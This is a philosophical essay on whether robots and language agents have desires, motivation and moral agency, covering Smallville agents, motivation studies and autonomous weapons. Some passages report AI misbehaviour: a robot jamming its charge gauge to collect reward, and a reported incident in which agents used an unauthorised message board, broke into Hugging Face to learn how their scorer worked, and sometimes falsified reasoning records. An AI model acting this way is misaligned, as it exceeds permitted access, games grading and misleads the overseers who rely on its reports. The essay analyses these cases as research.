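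The abstract *Desire homuncularism* turns Dennett's late view into a theory. It claims that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler desires, and illustrates this with a company and a volunteer club. A company that replaces its accountant goes on trying to make as much money as possible, because its employees only serve that goal. But if three keen birdwatchers join a walking club, the club will probably start to walk more slowly and visit more marshes, because its goals are made up of what its members want.

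The abstract argues that such a system is more deeply integrated and harder to fool. Changing a few numbers in a spreadsheet could make a company seem to have achieved its aim. Doing the same to the club would require deceiving the walkers and the birdwatchers separately. AlphaGo has a very complex model of Go, but its goal is as simple as a thermostat's. The abstract suggests that language models may be similar, although it is less obvious that everything they pursue comes down to one simple goal.

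The club is a poor guide to how caring begins, because its members already care about things. The lowest level Deacon describes consists of two processes that would each soon run down alone but that slow each other's decline. It is a stretch to call this caring. If it isn't caring, then somewhere between these processes and people, parts that don't care combine into something that does, and we need a further reason to think that electronic parts couldn't do the same. According to the abstract, a non-biological system could in principle have the right organisation.

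### Robots that can run down

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots something to lose by making them keep their own internal conditions within safe limits, as our bodies do with temperature and blood sugar. They suggested soft materials full of sensors, which would make the robots easier to damage and better at detecting it. They accepted that such machines might never have inner experience as people do, but thought the machines might behave more intelligently if they acted as though they had feelings.

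Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a simple version of the idea in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits or pictures of clothes, and let the pictures it processed raise or lower its learning rate. The network had to recognise the pictures correctly and regulate itself accordingly to stay able to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which kind of picture, the vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the changes were fastest. This is evidence that vulnerability can help a machine learn. It doesn't show that the network minded losing the ability to learn, and the researchers had decided what would harm it.

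A robot that has to keep its battery charged is a more familiar case. Suppose engineers reward it for bringing the charge closer to 80 per cent:

reward = previous distance from 80 − new distance from 80

If a robot with a target charge of 80 per cent charges its battery from 30 per cent to 60, its distance from the target falls from 50 to 20, so it receives a reward of 30. With enough training, it might learn to stop working, look for sockets and avoid rooms where it could get stuck.

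This robot needs power to keep moving, whereas a simulated robot with a simulated battery only imitates such a need. So it already has something that Jonas's torpedo lacks. But a car also needs petrol, and the enactivists ask for more than this. The robot does not make or repair its own parts, and after a year with a flat battery it will work again as soon as somebody charges it, whereas food will not revive an animal that has starved to death. The robot meets part of the enactivists' demand, and would meet more of it if running down did lasting damage that only its own efforts could prevent.

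Even then, we might doubt that it cared about its battery. Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Our robot similarly calculates its reward from a gauge, so it would get just as much reward by jamming the gauge at 80 as by charging. Spivak thinks that an AI in charge of its own servers would have to *want* them to be all right, and that repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. He says he doesn't know how to specify this, but expects someone will eventually build such a machine.

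We could test the robot by giving it access to the gauge. If it jams the gauge, its goal was the reading. If it repairs a faulty gauge that reads 80, it is at least tracking the charge itself. The test is an imperfect measure of caring, because people sometimes fail it too. Someone with toothache may take painkillers for weeks without seeing a dentist, but we wouldn't conclude that he has no stake in his teeth.

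Passing the test would not show that the robot felt anything when its battery ran low, or settle whether its other goals were its own. If Ted gave R2D3 a battery to protect, it might become harder to switch off, but it would still shoot the people Ted wanted shot. An enactivist could say that keeping charged was now the robot's own goal, while guarding the shack was still Ted's. Guarding would become R2D3's own goal only if it began to treat guarding as part of what it had to preserve, as the hunger striker does with her cause, or if it gained other concerns that could lead it to stop guarding.

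## Whether language agents want anything

One would have to study the program of Ted's robot to find out what its goal was. A language agent's goal is often an English sentence in a file that anyone can open. Tom's booking program, for example, might contain the line "The user has to be in Berlin by two." This line clearly affects what the program does, but it is less clear that the program therefore wants anything. Philosophers have argued about this mostly by discussing the inhabitants of a simulated town.

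### A party in Smallville

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a virtual town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants, all language agents. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes how these agents work. Each one starts with a short biography covering its job, relationships and goals. It also has a "memory stream", a growing list of English sentences about what it has observed. The list soon becomes too long to use all at once, so the program uses a language model to score the memories for importance and select those relevant to the present situation.

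The program also occasionally prompts the model to draw broader conclusions from recent memories, for instance about the agent's values or friendships, and adds these conclusions to the stream. The designers call this reflection. Each day the model writes a plan for the agent and can revise it if something unexpected happens.

Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe one step in how a language agent acts. The program puts the agent's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories into a prompt and asks the model what this character should do next. If the model answers that the character should invite Maria to a party, the program carries out the invitation in the simulated town and records what happened. Only the text changes during this process, while the model's weights stay the same.

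One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident of Smallville, asked what they would like to do at the party, and added their suggestions to the plan.

Smallville, an early example, ran on a version of GPT-3.5. The agents of 2026 write out long chains of reasoning and operate real software, and hundreds of them can divide up a project that lasts for days. Developers also train the underlying models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. As a result, much of what steers a recent agent is in the model rather than in a file. Philosophers still use Smallville because its agents' goals and memories are easy to inspect.

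### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether things can go well or badly for language agents, but much of their argument is about belief and desire. They review the main theories of these states and conclude that, on most of the theories, the Smallville agents have beliefs and desires.

If desires are dispositions to act, as Stalnaker thought, then the party planner's desire is the sentence about wanting to hold a party, and its beliefs are the sentences about what it has seen. If it had recorded that Maria was at the shop instead of the cafe, it would presumably have gone to the shop to invite her. The planner also has this desire on Dennett's view, because its many conversations seem unconnected unless one supposes that it is trying to organise a party.

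Some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires takes more than behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that they are internal states that mean something, have effects and largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the memory stream meet these conditions. Fodor also thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents' inner language is English.

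On some theories, language agents may not fully have beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly in dispositions to have certain experiences, so an agent without experiences could only be a borderline believer. Under theories that define desire by pleasure, a language agent that plans a party has no desires if it cannot feel pleasure. A theory that defines mental states by the detailed workings of human psychology might also exclude the agent, because it works so differently from a human.

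The survey makes a good case that the planner has thin desires. It is a weaker guide to whether the planner has anything more, because agreement among most theories is weak evidence on that question. The theories were mostly developed with people and animals in mind. In people and animals, goals, feelings and other connected concerns usually occur together, so theorists had little reason to say which of these a desire can exist without.

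We have a reason to treat the sentence about the planner's desire as the desire itself, at least in the thin sense, and not only as a description. Once the sentence is in the file, the model normally writes what a person with that goal would do, so the sentence can hardly be out of date. By contrast, if Ines finds an old note saying that she wants to learn Italian, the note may no longer be true, and then it will not move her.

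Writers on the dangers of AI often use "want" only to describe how an AI behaves. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when things change. This definition leaves open whether the AI has anything like human desires or feelings.

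### Puppets and novelists

If sentences that guide behaviour are enough for desire, too many things may count as having desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and works out what each would do at every stage of the story. Few people would say the characters really want anything.

A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this example to suggest that a system has no beliefs or desires of its own if the explanation of its behaviour always depends on someone else's mental states about that same behaviour. A novelist's characters fail this test. They think companies fail it too, because when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers thinking that Microsoft is suing. List and Pettit would disagree, since a company can accept things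 that most of its members reject.

The Smallville agents seem to pass, because Park and colleagues had no thoughts about whether the party planner should invite Maria. But the language model may have had some. The program prompts the model for what the character should do next, and the novelist asks herself the same question. If the model has beliefs about the planner, then the planner is the model's puppet, because those beliefs are part of the explanation for the invitation.

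Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the model is part of the agent. They compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and nobody is a puppet of her own cortex. But the same model served as the cortex for all 25 inhabitants, so the reply works only if there is some way to divide the model's activity into a separate share for each.

The condition also has trouble with people who follow orders. If a cook makes whatever the head chef calls for, the explanation of every dish includes the chef's thoughts about it. The cook isn't a puppet, because the explanation also includes her own wish to do her job. So the test should exclude a system only if none of its own desires help explain what it does. That is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing which of the system's states are desires, and the test doesn't provide a way to identify them.

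### Butlin on goals and desires

Butlin's "The agency in language agents" is a reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. His verdicts, reported by Sorbonne Université, rest on much the same standard he uses for reward-trained systems, which is whether a system learns to produce outputs that serve its goals over a series of steps.

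By this standard, a chatbot that has only learned to predict text is a borderline case. A chatbot tuned with human feedback passes, although its training rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. The Smallville agents pass because their memories, reflections and lists of goals let them learn which actions are useful. The clearest case is Reflexion, a design in which an agent evaluates its own attempts and applies the lessons to the next one.

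Butlin accepts that the party planner is an agent. He thinks it is in one way closer to having desires than an animal or a game-playing program, because it represents its goal explicitly. But he denies that representing a goal amounts to desiring it. Radio Man's odd state also guides his actions, yet it is isolated from his other concerns. If that state isn't a desire, the sentence stating the planner's goal may not be one either.

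Butlin adds two conditions. A system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, so that an action that doesn't serve its goal is a mistake. It must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together.

The first condition is a problem for the planner because its language model learned to predict words. If an inhabitant's biography describes him as a hopeless procrastinator who longs to finish his novel, a good prediction might have him spend the morning tidying his desk. The model would then have done its original job well, although tidying does nothing for the novel. Butlin thinks that training may also have given such models the job of finding actions that serve a stated goal, but that research is needed to find out. This is more plausible for models that developers have since trained to complete long tasks.

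As for the second condition, people's desires change with experience. Frustration makes us give some up, new activities create others, and we endorse or suppress desires when we reflect on them. If a woman's Valentine's parties went badly three years in a row, she would probably lose interest in hosting them. The Smallville agent's goal would still be in the biography its designers wrote. Its reflections can include conclusions about its values, but they do not rewrite the goal.

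The Radio Man case does not support these conditions equally. He already seems to meet the first, since he works out where the radios are and how to reach them safely. The case supports the second only if he fails to want radios because his state is isolated, whereas Smithies and Weiss would say he fails to want them because he feels no attraction to them. Butlin's view is more plausible if a man who saved for a bigger house to hold more radios would want radios whatever he felt, as seems right.

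Even then, the example supports requiring that a desire fit with an agent's other current desires, not that it have a particular origin. If somebody woke up with a sudden wish to paint, and the wish shaped her plans and gave way when her children needed her, most people would call it a desire without asking how she got it.

Neither of Butlin's conditions mentions feeling, and he has not ruled out desires in newer systems. According to PhilPeople's abstract of his chapter "Desire in AI", reinforcement learning resembles the learning associated with human and animal desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites his recent work among arguments that language models can form something like desires.

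Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction affects how well a life goes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent may be genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, whereas compulsions and habits bypass such reasoning. This test would count language agents as genuinely attracted to some actions, but it would also wrongly count the man in Gosling's example who gives up his walk to visit a depressed acquaintance. He presumably reasons his way to the visit, yet his heart sinks at the thought of it. The talk abstract *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* notes that if genuine desires must be connected to experience, a machine without experiences could have desires but no welfare.

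### Whether the wants belong to a character

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced the replies that language models do, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative. He asks whether we should say the same of the models, and which desires would lie behind their words. A sceptic may answer that any desires belong to a character the model plays, just as the desire for the crown belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor, who wants to give a good performance.

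Many researchers have held what Beckmann and Butlin call the simulator view. On this view, a language model that has learned to predict text can produce characters, such as a knowledgeable physician or a paranoid conspiracy theorist. The model isn't an agent itself, and its characters are too many and too short-lived to count as minds.

Recent experiments make the characters look more substantial. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. They argue that training makes a model play one persona, the helpful assistant, by default. Researchers have found patterns in models' activations that correspond to personality traits. Strengthening one of these patterns can make a model give malicious answers on almost any subject, as can training it to write insecure code.

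Beckmann and Butlin cite a result that bears directly on desire. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, this pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, one meant to trick people into giving away passwords. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same pattern becomes strong for phishing.

The comparison between a language model and an actor fails when we ask what each wants. The actor's own wishes persist while he plays Macbeth, and we can find out about them by meeting him after the show. If a model's preferences change along with its persona, there may be no performer underneath with different ones. The sceptic can conclude that nobody there wants anything, but one could equally say that the persona's wants are the only ones there are.

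For thin desires, it matters less than it first appears that a language agent is playing a role. An actor playing Macbeth kills no one when he stabs Duncan, but a program playing a travel assistant really does buy the ticket. Something in the system directed the purchase at getting Tom to Berlin, even if that something was part of a role. The role does affect whose desire it is. It also makes expressions of feeling harder to interpret, because a model playing a keen assistant would write that it was delighted whether or not anything felt delight.

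To say who has a desire, we have to decide what counts as one mind. Beckmann and Butlin think there are three good candidates. One is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever machines it runs on. The other two involve the persona.

They defend the first candidate with an experiment on rhyme. Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word, and it influenced each word until the line ended with "a starving rabbit". The pattern comes before the action, guides it and brings about what it represents, much as an intention does. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would read the same text but form its own plan, and might end the line with another word. So an intention can be present during a conversation without being in the transcript.

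The same idea would help Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The processing that led to the party planner's invitations was separate from the processing for the other 24 residents, though one model did all of it. But the program sent the model a new prompt at every step, so on this way of counting, the planner might be a series of short-lived minds that shared a written record.

### What models say they are motivated to do

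Researchers have also tried to measure motivation, though mostly in models on their own rather than in language agents. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave 1,305 tasks to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before each task, they asked the model to rate its motivation to do it from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and tedious tasks such as counting to a billion got low ones. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

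In separate sessions, the researchers offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it. Models were more likely to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The researchers stopped the model as soon as it chose, so this part of the study doesn't show whether models persist at the tasks they select.

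When the models did carry out tasks, another language model graded the results. The ratings the models had given beforehand correlated at 0.33 with the overall quality of the work and at 0.31 with apparent effort. Both correlations are modest, but Nahum and colleagues say they are comparable to those in studies of people.

The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence or two before the task. A promise of $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task, but such encouragements had mixed effects on the quality of the work. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both its ratings and the quality of its work. But that message ended with "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that put in less effort may have been doing as it was told.

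The ratings could also be predictions of how well the model will do. A model may give a low score to counting to a billion because it can't do it, and then do it badly. This would explain why higher ratings go with better performance, and it fits the finding that motivation ratings rose with the models' ratings of their own mastery of a task. But the models also gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do. Those ratings may reflect how people talk about such things. In a survey of 162 people that covered 60 of the tasks, one group judged how motivated a typical human would be to do them, and the other judged how motivated a typical AI system would be. The judgments about humans had a correlation of 0.47 with the models' own ratings.

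Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but make no claim about inner states. The study is some evidence that models have stable dispositions to choose one task over another. It is hardly evidence of feeling, because a model that had learned which tasks people enjoy could give the same ratings without enjoying anything.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a more demanding test. If you want something, you will normally try harder when that would get it for you. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different kinds of animal. The choices were very consistent, and a ranking based on some of them predicted the rest with 94 per cent accuracy on average.

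Then they told each model that it was competing to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in half of the prompts and from the bottom third in the other half. Three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

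| What the researchers compared | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance, and no model improved reliably on any of the four tasks. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not make the models write better than they did with no incentive. The models were able to do better, and did when the researchers urged them to.

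A reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did have an effect, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. The prompts also told models to focus solely on the topic, which might have led an obedient model to ignore the sponsor, but it should then have ignored the harmful outcomes too.

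Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that the chosen outcomes motivate a model. This seems right, and it should make us cautious about a model's statements of what it would like. But the models may still have motives. They wrote worse when success would have funded something like research into biological weapons, and one natural explanation is that they were averse, at least in the thin sense, to helping with it.

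The two studies also measured different things. Nahum and colleagues asked about tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed its consequences. Together, the results suggest that the instructions in a prompt affect a model's work much more than the model's stated preferences do. That fits Smallville, where the goal is part of the prompt. A language agent may tenaciously pursue the goal in its prompt even if the outcomes its underlying model ranks highest don't affect the model's work.

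### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their computer security skills. OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents. Stealing the answers did not seem to be the main aim.

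In one sense this is obviously a statement about motives. Whether it is literally true of the agents depends on what a motive is.

| Account of desire | What must be true if the agents wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|
| A disposition to act (Stalnaker) | They were disposed to do whatever would reveal how it worked, if their beliefs were true |
| A useful interpretation (Dennett) | Supposing that they had this aim predicts what they did better than a description without aims |
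| An inner representation (Fodor) | A state that represented this aim helped to cause the attack |
| A reward for learning (Schroeder) | They represented this knowledge, or the passing grade it might bring, as a reward of the kind that drives learning |
| A goal among other concerns (Butlin) | They chose the attack by practical reasoning, and could revise the aim to fit their other aims |
| A disposition to feel (Smithies) | The thought of knowing how it worked, or of passing, would have given them pleasure |

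The first two rows have the most support. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they assumed the scorer was checking how they had got them. If it was, information about the scorer would be much more useful to them than stolen answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents' behaviour therefore makes sense only in light of something false they had accepted, like that of the man who mixes petrol with tonic.

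One could test the interpretation further with Ward and colleagues' method, by giving new agents in the same position a full description of the scorer and seeing whether they still go after Hugging Face. If they do, they want something other than information about the scorer.

It is also unclear whose success the agents wanted. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own passing grade would have had little reason to do that. One agent did much of the organising and sent out hundreds of assignments, but that doesn't make the others its puppets, just as taking orders from a head chef doesn't make a cook a puppet.

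For Fodor's account, the obvious evidence is the agents' written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 records of it, far too many for people to read, and relied heavily on AI agents to review them, though these were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. Even an accurate record might omit what actually motivated an agent, so one would want to find the aim in the model's activations and change it.

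Butlin's conditions are harder to check. The agents compared plans and dropped the ones that looked hopeless, which is a good sign of practical reasoning. We know much less about whether they could have come to care less about the grade. If they couldn't, Butlin could still say that they were agents with a goal, and METR's statement would be true in that weaker sense.

The last row has the least evidence. When agents discovered the message board, they often wrote as though they were thrilled, and one began with "OH MY GOD!" But the models learned from text by people, who write this way when they are excited, so the agents could have written it without feeling anything. If they felt nothing, then on Smithies's account they had no desire to understand the scorer, and METR's explanation would need another word for what drove them.

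Agents also noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. This doesn't count against the idea that they wanted to understand the scorer. A man can know he shouldn't open his neighbour's post and still open it because he wants to know what is inside.

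## Acting for moral reasons without feeling

If one of OpenAI's agents had refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, its reason might have been that breaking in was wrong, or that it expected to get a lower score. Only the first is a moral reason, and many philosophers think that a machine without feelings could never act for one. Much of the debate has been about weapons.

### A weapon that holds its fire

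In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Their arguments concerned weapons more advanced than any then in use. Heller (2023) reports that armies have since used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides have used them in Ukraine.

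Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and a machine can only follow such a list. A blog post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), replies that a machine could learn from sample cases instead. Language models now discuss hard moral cases without anyone having written out the rules, so the first argument looks weaker than it did.

The second argument applies even to a machine that always makes the right choice:

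1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as a desire and a belief, or taking some fact to count in favour of what one does.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.

So an autonomous weapon can do the right thing, but not for the right reason. To support the first premise, Purves and his colleagues describe a racist who fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but kills out of hatred. They think it would be wrong to deploy him. Their second example, which Madock (2024) also discusses in *Robot warfare*, is a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing people. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like this soldier.

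Suppose an enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and an autonomous weapon holds its fire. The weapon might have a rule that blocks the trigger whenever its camera detects raised hands. In that case it responds in one fixed way, like a vending machine, and doesn't act for a reason. But it might instead be a planner that loses points for unlawful killings. Then the man's surrender is its motivating reason for holding fire, because his surrender means that shooting him would lose points. If a planner can have thin desires, the third premise is false.

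Purves and his colleagues could still claim that no machine acts for *moral* reasons. The planner that avoids penalties doesn't seem to, and neither does a soldier who spares a prisoner only because he fears a court martial. But engineers could set the penalty to zero and see whether the weapon still spared people who surrendered. They could also test it on cases that the penalties never covered, such as a man too badly burned to raise his hands. If the weapon spared him because it represented him as helpless and gave weight to his life, it would be odd to say that it had no moral reason for sparing him, so a critic would have to say that it didn't understand the reason.

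Another question is how much acting for the right reason matters. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a weapon that can't use moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his colleagues accept that such a difference could outweigh their objection, which they don't present as grounds for an absolute ban.

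This helps them answer Madock, who says their argument would absurdly condemn a war in which only robots fight and nobody dies. With no people on the battlefield, the robots wouldn't be making life-and-death decisions about people, and in any case the lives saved could outweigh the objection to using robots.

The comparison with the two soldiers is weaker. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason are preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right one but may not. This is a good reply to the example of the racist, because his hatred repels us and a weapon has none. The sociopath doesn't hate anyone either, but we may object to him because we doubt that he would obey the rules when nobody was watching, which is a worry about what he would do rather than his reasons. Even Skerker, Purves and Jenkins,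 in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that to act for moral reasons, one must understand what it is to harm somebody, and that this takes some experience of pain and pleasure. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as we do, but they have no experiences, so they feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She thinks that algorithms resemble them in some respects, and that neither is a moral agent.

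For example, if you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it will move. But Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason if it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but Véliz thinks the woman's difficulty would be an instruction for the robot, not a reason.

Véliz also expects such machines to make mistakes. If a programmer told one not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, it would refuse to vaccinate children. She allows that the programmer could add an exception, but thinks other cases would always turn up. Like Haugeland's prediction about translation, this is a claim about performance, and current language models can easily produce an explanation of why children should be vaccinated even if it makes them cry. Her claim about understanding doesn't depend on this prediction, since a moral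 zombie would make no more mistakes than we do.

Kenneth Himma also rules out unfeeling machines, but according to Semler, he does so because he holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Véliz also requires the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Chalmers's Vulcan epidemiologist is conscious but feels neither. A requirement of consciousness would not exclude her, but Véliz's would, even if she worked all night because she knew that the disease was killing people. It is hard to believe that she wouldn't be acting for a moral reason.

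Himma's requirement avoids that result, but it is harder to see why the requirement should matter. The Vulcan can see that a departures board is blue, but seeing this does not help her understand what is bad about dying of a disease. If she understands that without feeling, it is unclear why a machine would need to experience colour to do the same.

Véliz also appeals to Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate us to act morally. But the best modern argument for that view, Smith's, shows only that an agent needs a thin desire. Semler points out that a being without consciousness could have a thin desire for other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

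On understanding, Semler replies that we have a concept of pain for thinking about others that doesn't depend on what pain feels like. A machine could know how pain affects people, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. We understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what the octopus feels.

Véliz can say that we understand this because we have felt pain ourselves. She doesn't think it has to be the same kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler objects that people who have only been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, so any understanding they have of it can't come from their own sadness. But this shows that a little experience isn't enough, while Véliz claims only that some is necessary. Semler admits that the case for moral understanding without any consciousness is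 partly speculative, because no known being has such understanding.

Perhaps the best way to make progress is to ask what an unfeeling machine would get wrong. Someone who has been burned knows at once that a burn is much worse than a bruise. The machine would have to learn this from what people say and from what they give up to avoid burns. It could learn enough to decide whom to treat first, but it still would not know what a burn feels like. Véliz needs to show that it therefore cannot treat the burn as a reason to help, and her examples seem to assume this.

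### What psychopaths can tell us

Psychopaths might seem to be a test case, because they can say what other people consider wrong but feel little or no guilt about doing it. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents. Since psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, she has to add that these feelings are necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that emotions such as guilt may also be necessary. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

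Semler suggests two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand that what they do is wrong and do it anyway, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fall short of moral agency because of other problems, such as difficulty governing themselves rationally.

A related dispute is whether moral agency requires empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued that it doesn't, because autistic people lack empathy and can still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola distinguished working out what others feel from sharing their feelings. On her account, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but poor at sharing it, while the reverse is true of autistic people, so she concluded that moral agency requires sharing feelings. Kennett and Aaltola disagreed partly because they described autistic people differently.

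Further psychological research might settle whether psychopaths understand that an act is wrong or only that others call it wrong, but not whether someone who understands that it is wrong and doesn't care is a moral agent. Even if we agreed on that, we would learn little about machines. If psychopaths are moral agents, moral agency doesn't require guilt or sympathy, but it might still require some capacity for feeling. If they aren't, any of several deficits that occur together in them might be the reason. Psychopaths also want things for themselves that conflict with other people's interests, and a machine without feelings need not have such desires.

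### Doing wrong and deserving blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that there can be a "mind-less morality". As Véliz reports, they call an agent morally accountable for an action if it is the source of that action and the action causes moral good or evil. To be morally *responsible*, it must also have the right mental states.

Véliz gives the example of some American colleges, which sell expensive degrees that do little for a student's job prospects. Algorithms find customers by searching for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Floridi and Sanders could hold such an algorithm accountable for the harm without claiming that it understands what it is doing. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target of praise or blame.

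Knowing which program caused the harm has some use, because somebody has to change it or switch it off. But this kind of accountability does not answer Purves and his colleagues, since a program can cause harm without having any reasons. Semler considers the account highly revisionary and tries to show that machines could meet the usual, stricter requirements.

*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), a doctoral thesis, separates the two questions better by distinguishing agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be held responsible. A small child shows why this distinction might be useful. She may know that it is wrong to hit her brother, and stop when she sees that he is hurt, but we wouldn't blame her as we would blame an adult. She can respond to some moral reasons without being fully responsible for what she does.

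Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be agents of both kinds, but that existing ones are neither, because they lack mental states and have very little moral competence. The claim about mental states is doubtful if planners and language agents have thin desires. Semler also thinks it wrong to hand moral decisions over to such systems even when their outputs are reliable, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Purves and his colleagues say something similar about weapons, but Semler doesn't require feeling.

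Blame may require feeling even if responding to moral reasons doesn't. Madock describes Robert Sparrow's argument that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. Véliz agrees that locking a robot in a cell would be a show, not a punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that military robots will make mistakes, so they need to respond appropriately when people blame them. If someone shouted at a robot for shooting a medic, it could learn from the criticism by treating it as evidence of a serious error and becoming more careful, but this wouldn't mean that it deserved to suffer.

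Semler argues that a machine without feelings could still be praiseworthy, but accepts that some forms of praise, such as those meant to make someone happy, would be out of place. An unfeeling machine might therefore act rightly or wrongly, for moral reasons, and yet be a poor target for punishment. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that robots are not responsible when their values come from their makers, giving such a machine feelings would not make it responsible.

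### Intentions in law

Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly take the blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The manufacturer might have warned the army about the weapon's limits, the officer who sent it didn't control its decisions, and the weapon couldn't suffer. The law faces a similar problem whenever liability depends on mens rea, a mental element such as intent or knowledge. Companies might escape liability by using programs that have no intentions.

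In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts should presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a legal rule depends on whether a person acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

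In American law, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose a language model lists crimes that a senator never committed. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its answers. A user who published the list would still face the ordinary rules, with some adjustments, because users have intentions. Replacing a person with an AI system shouldn't generally lower anyone's duty of care. If a company uses AI to manage clients' money as a trustee would, it should owe them the same high standard of care as it would without AI.

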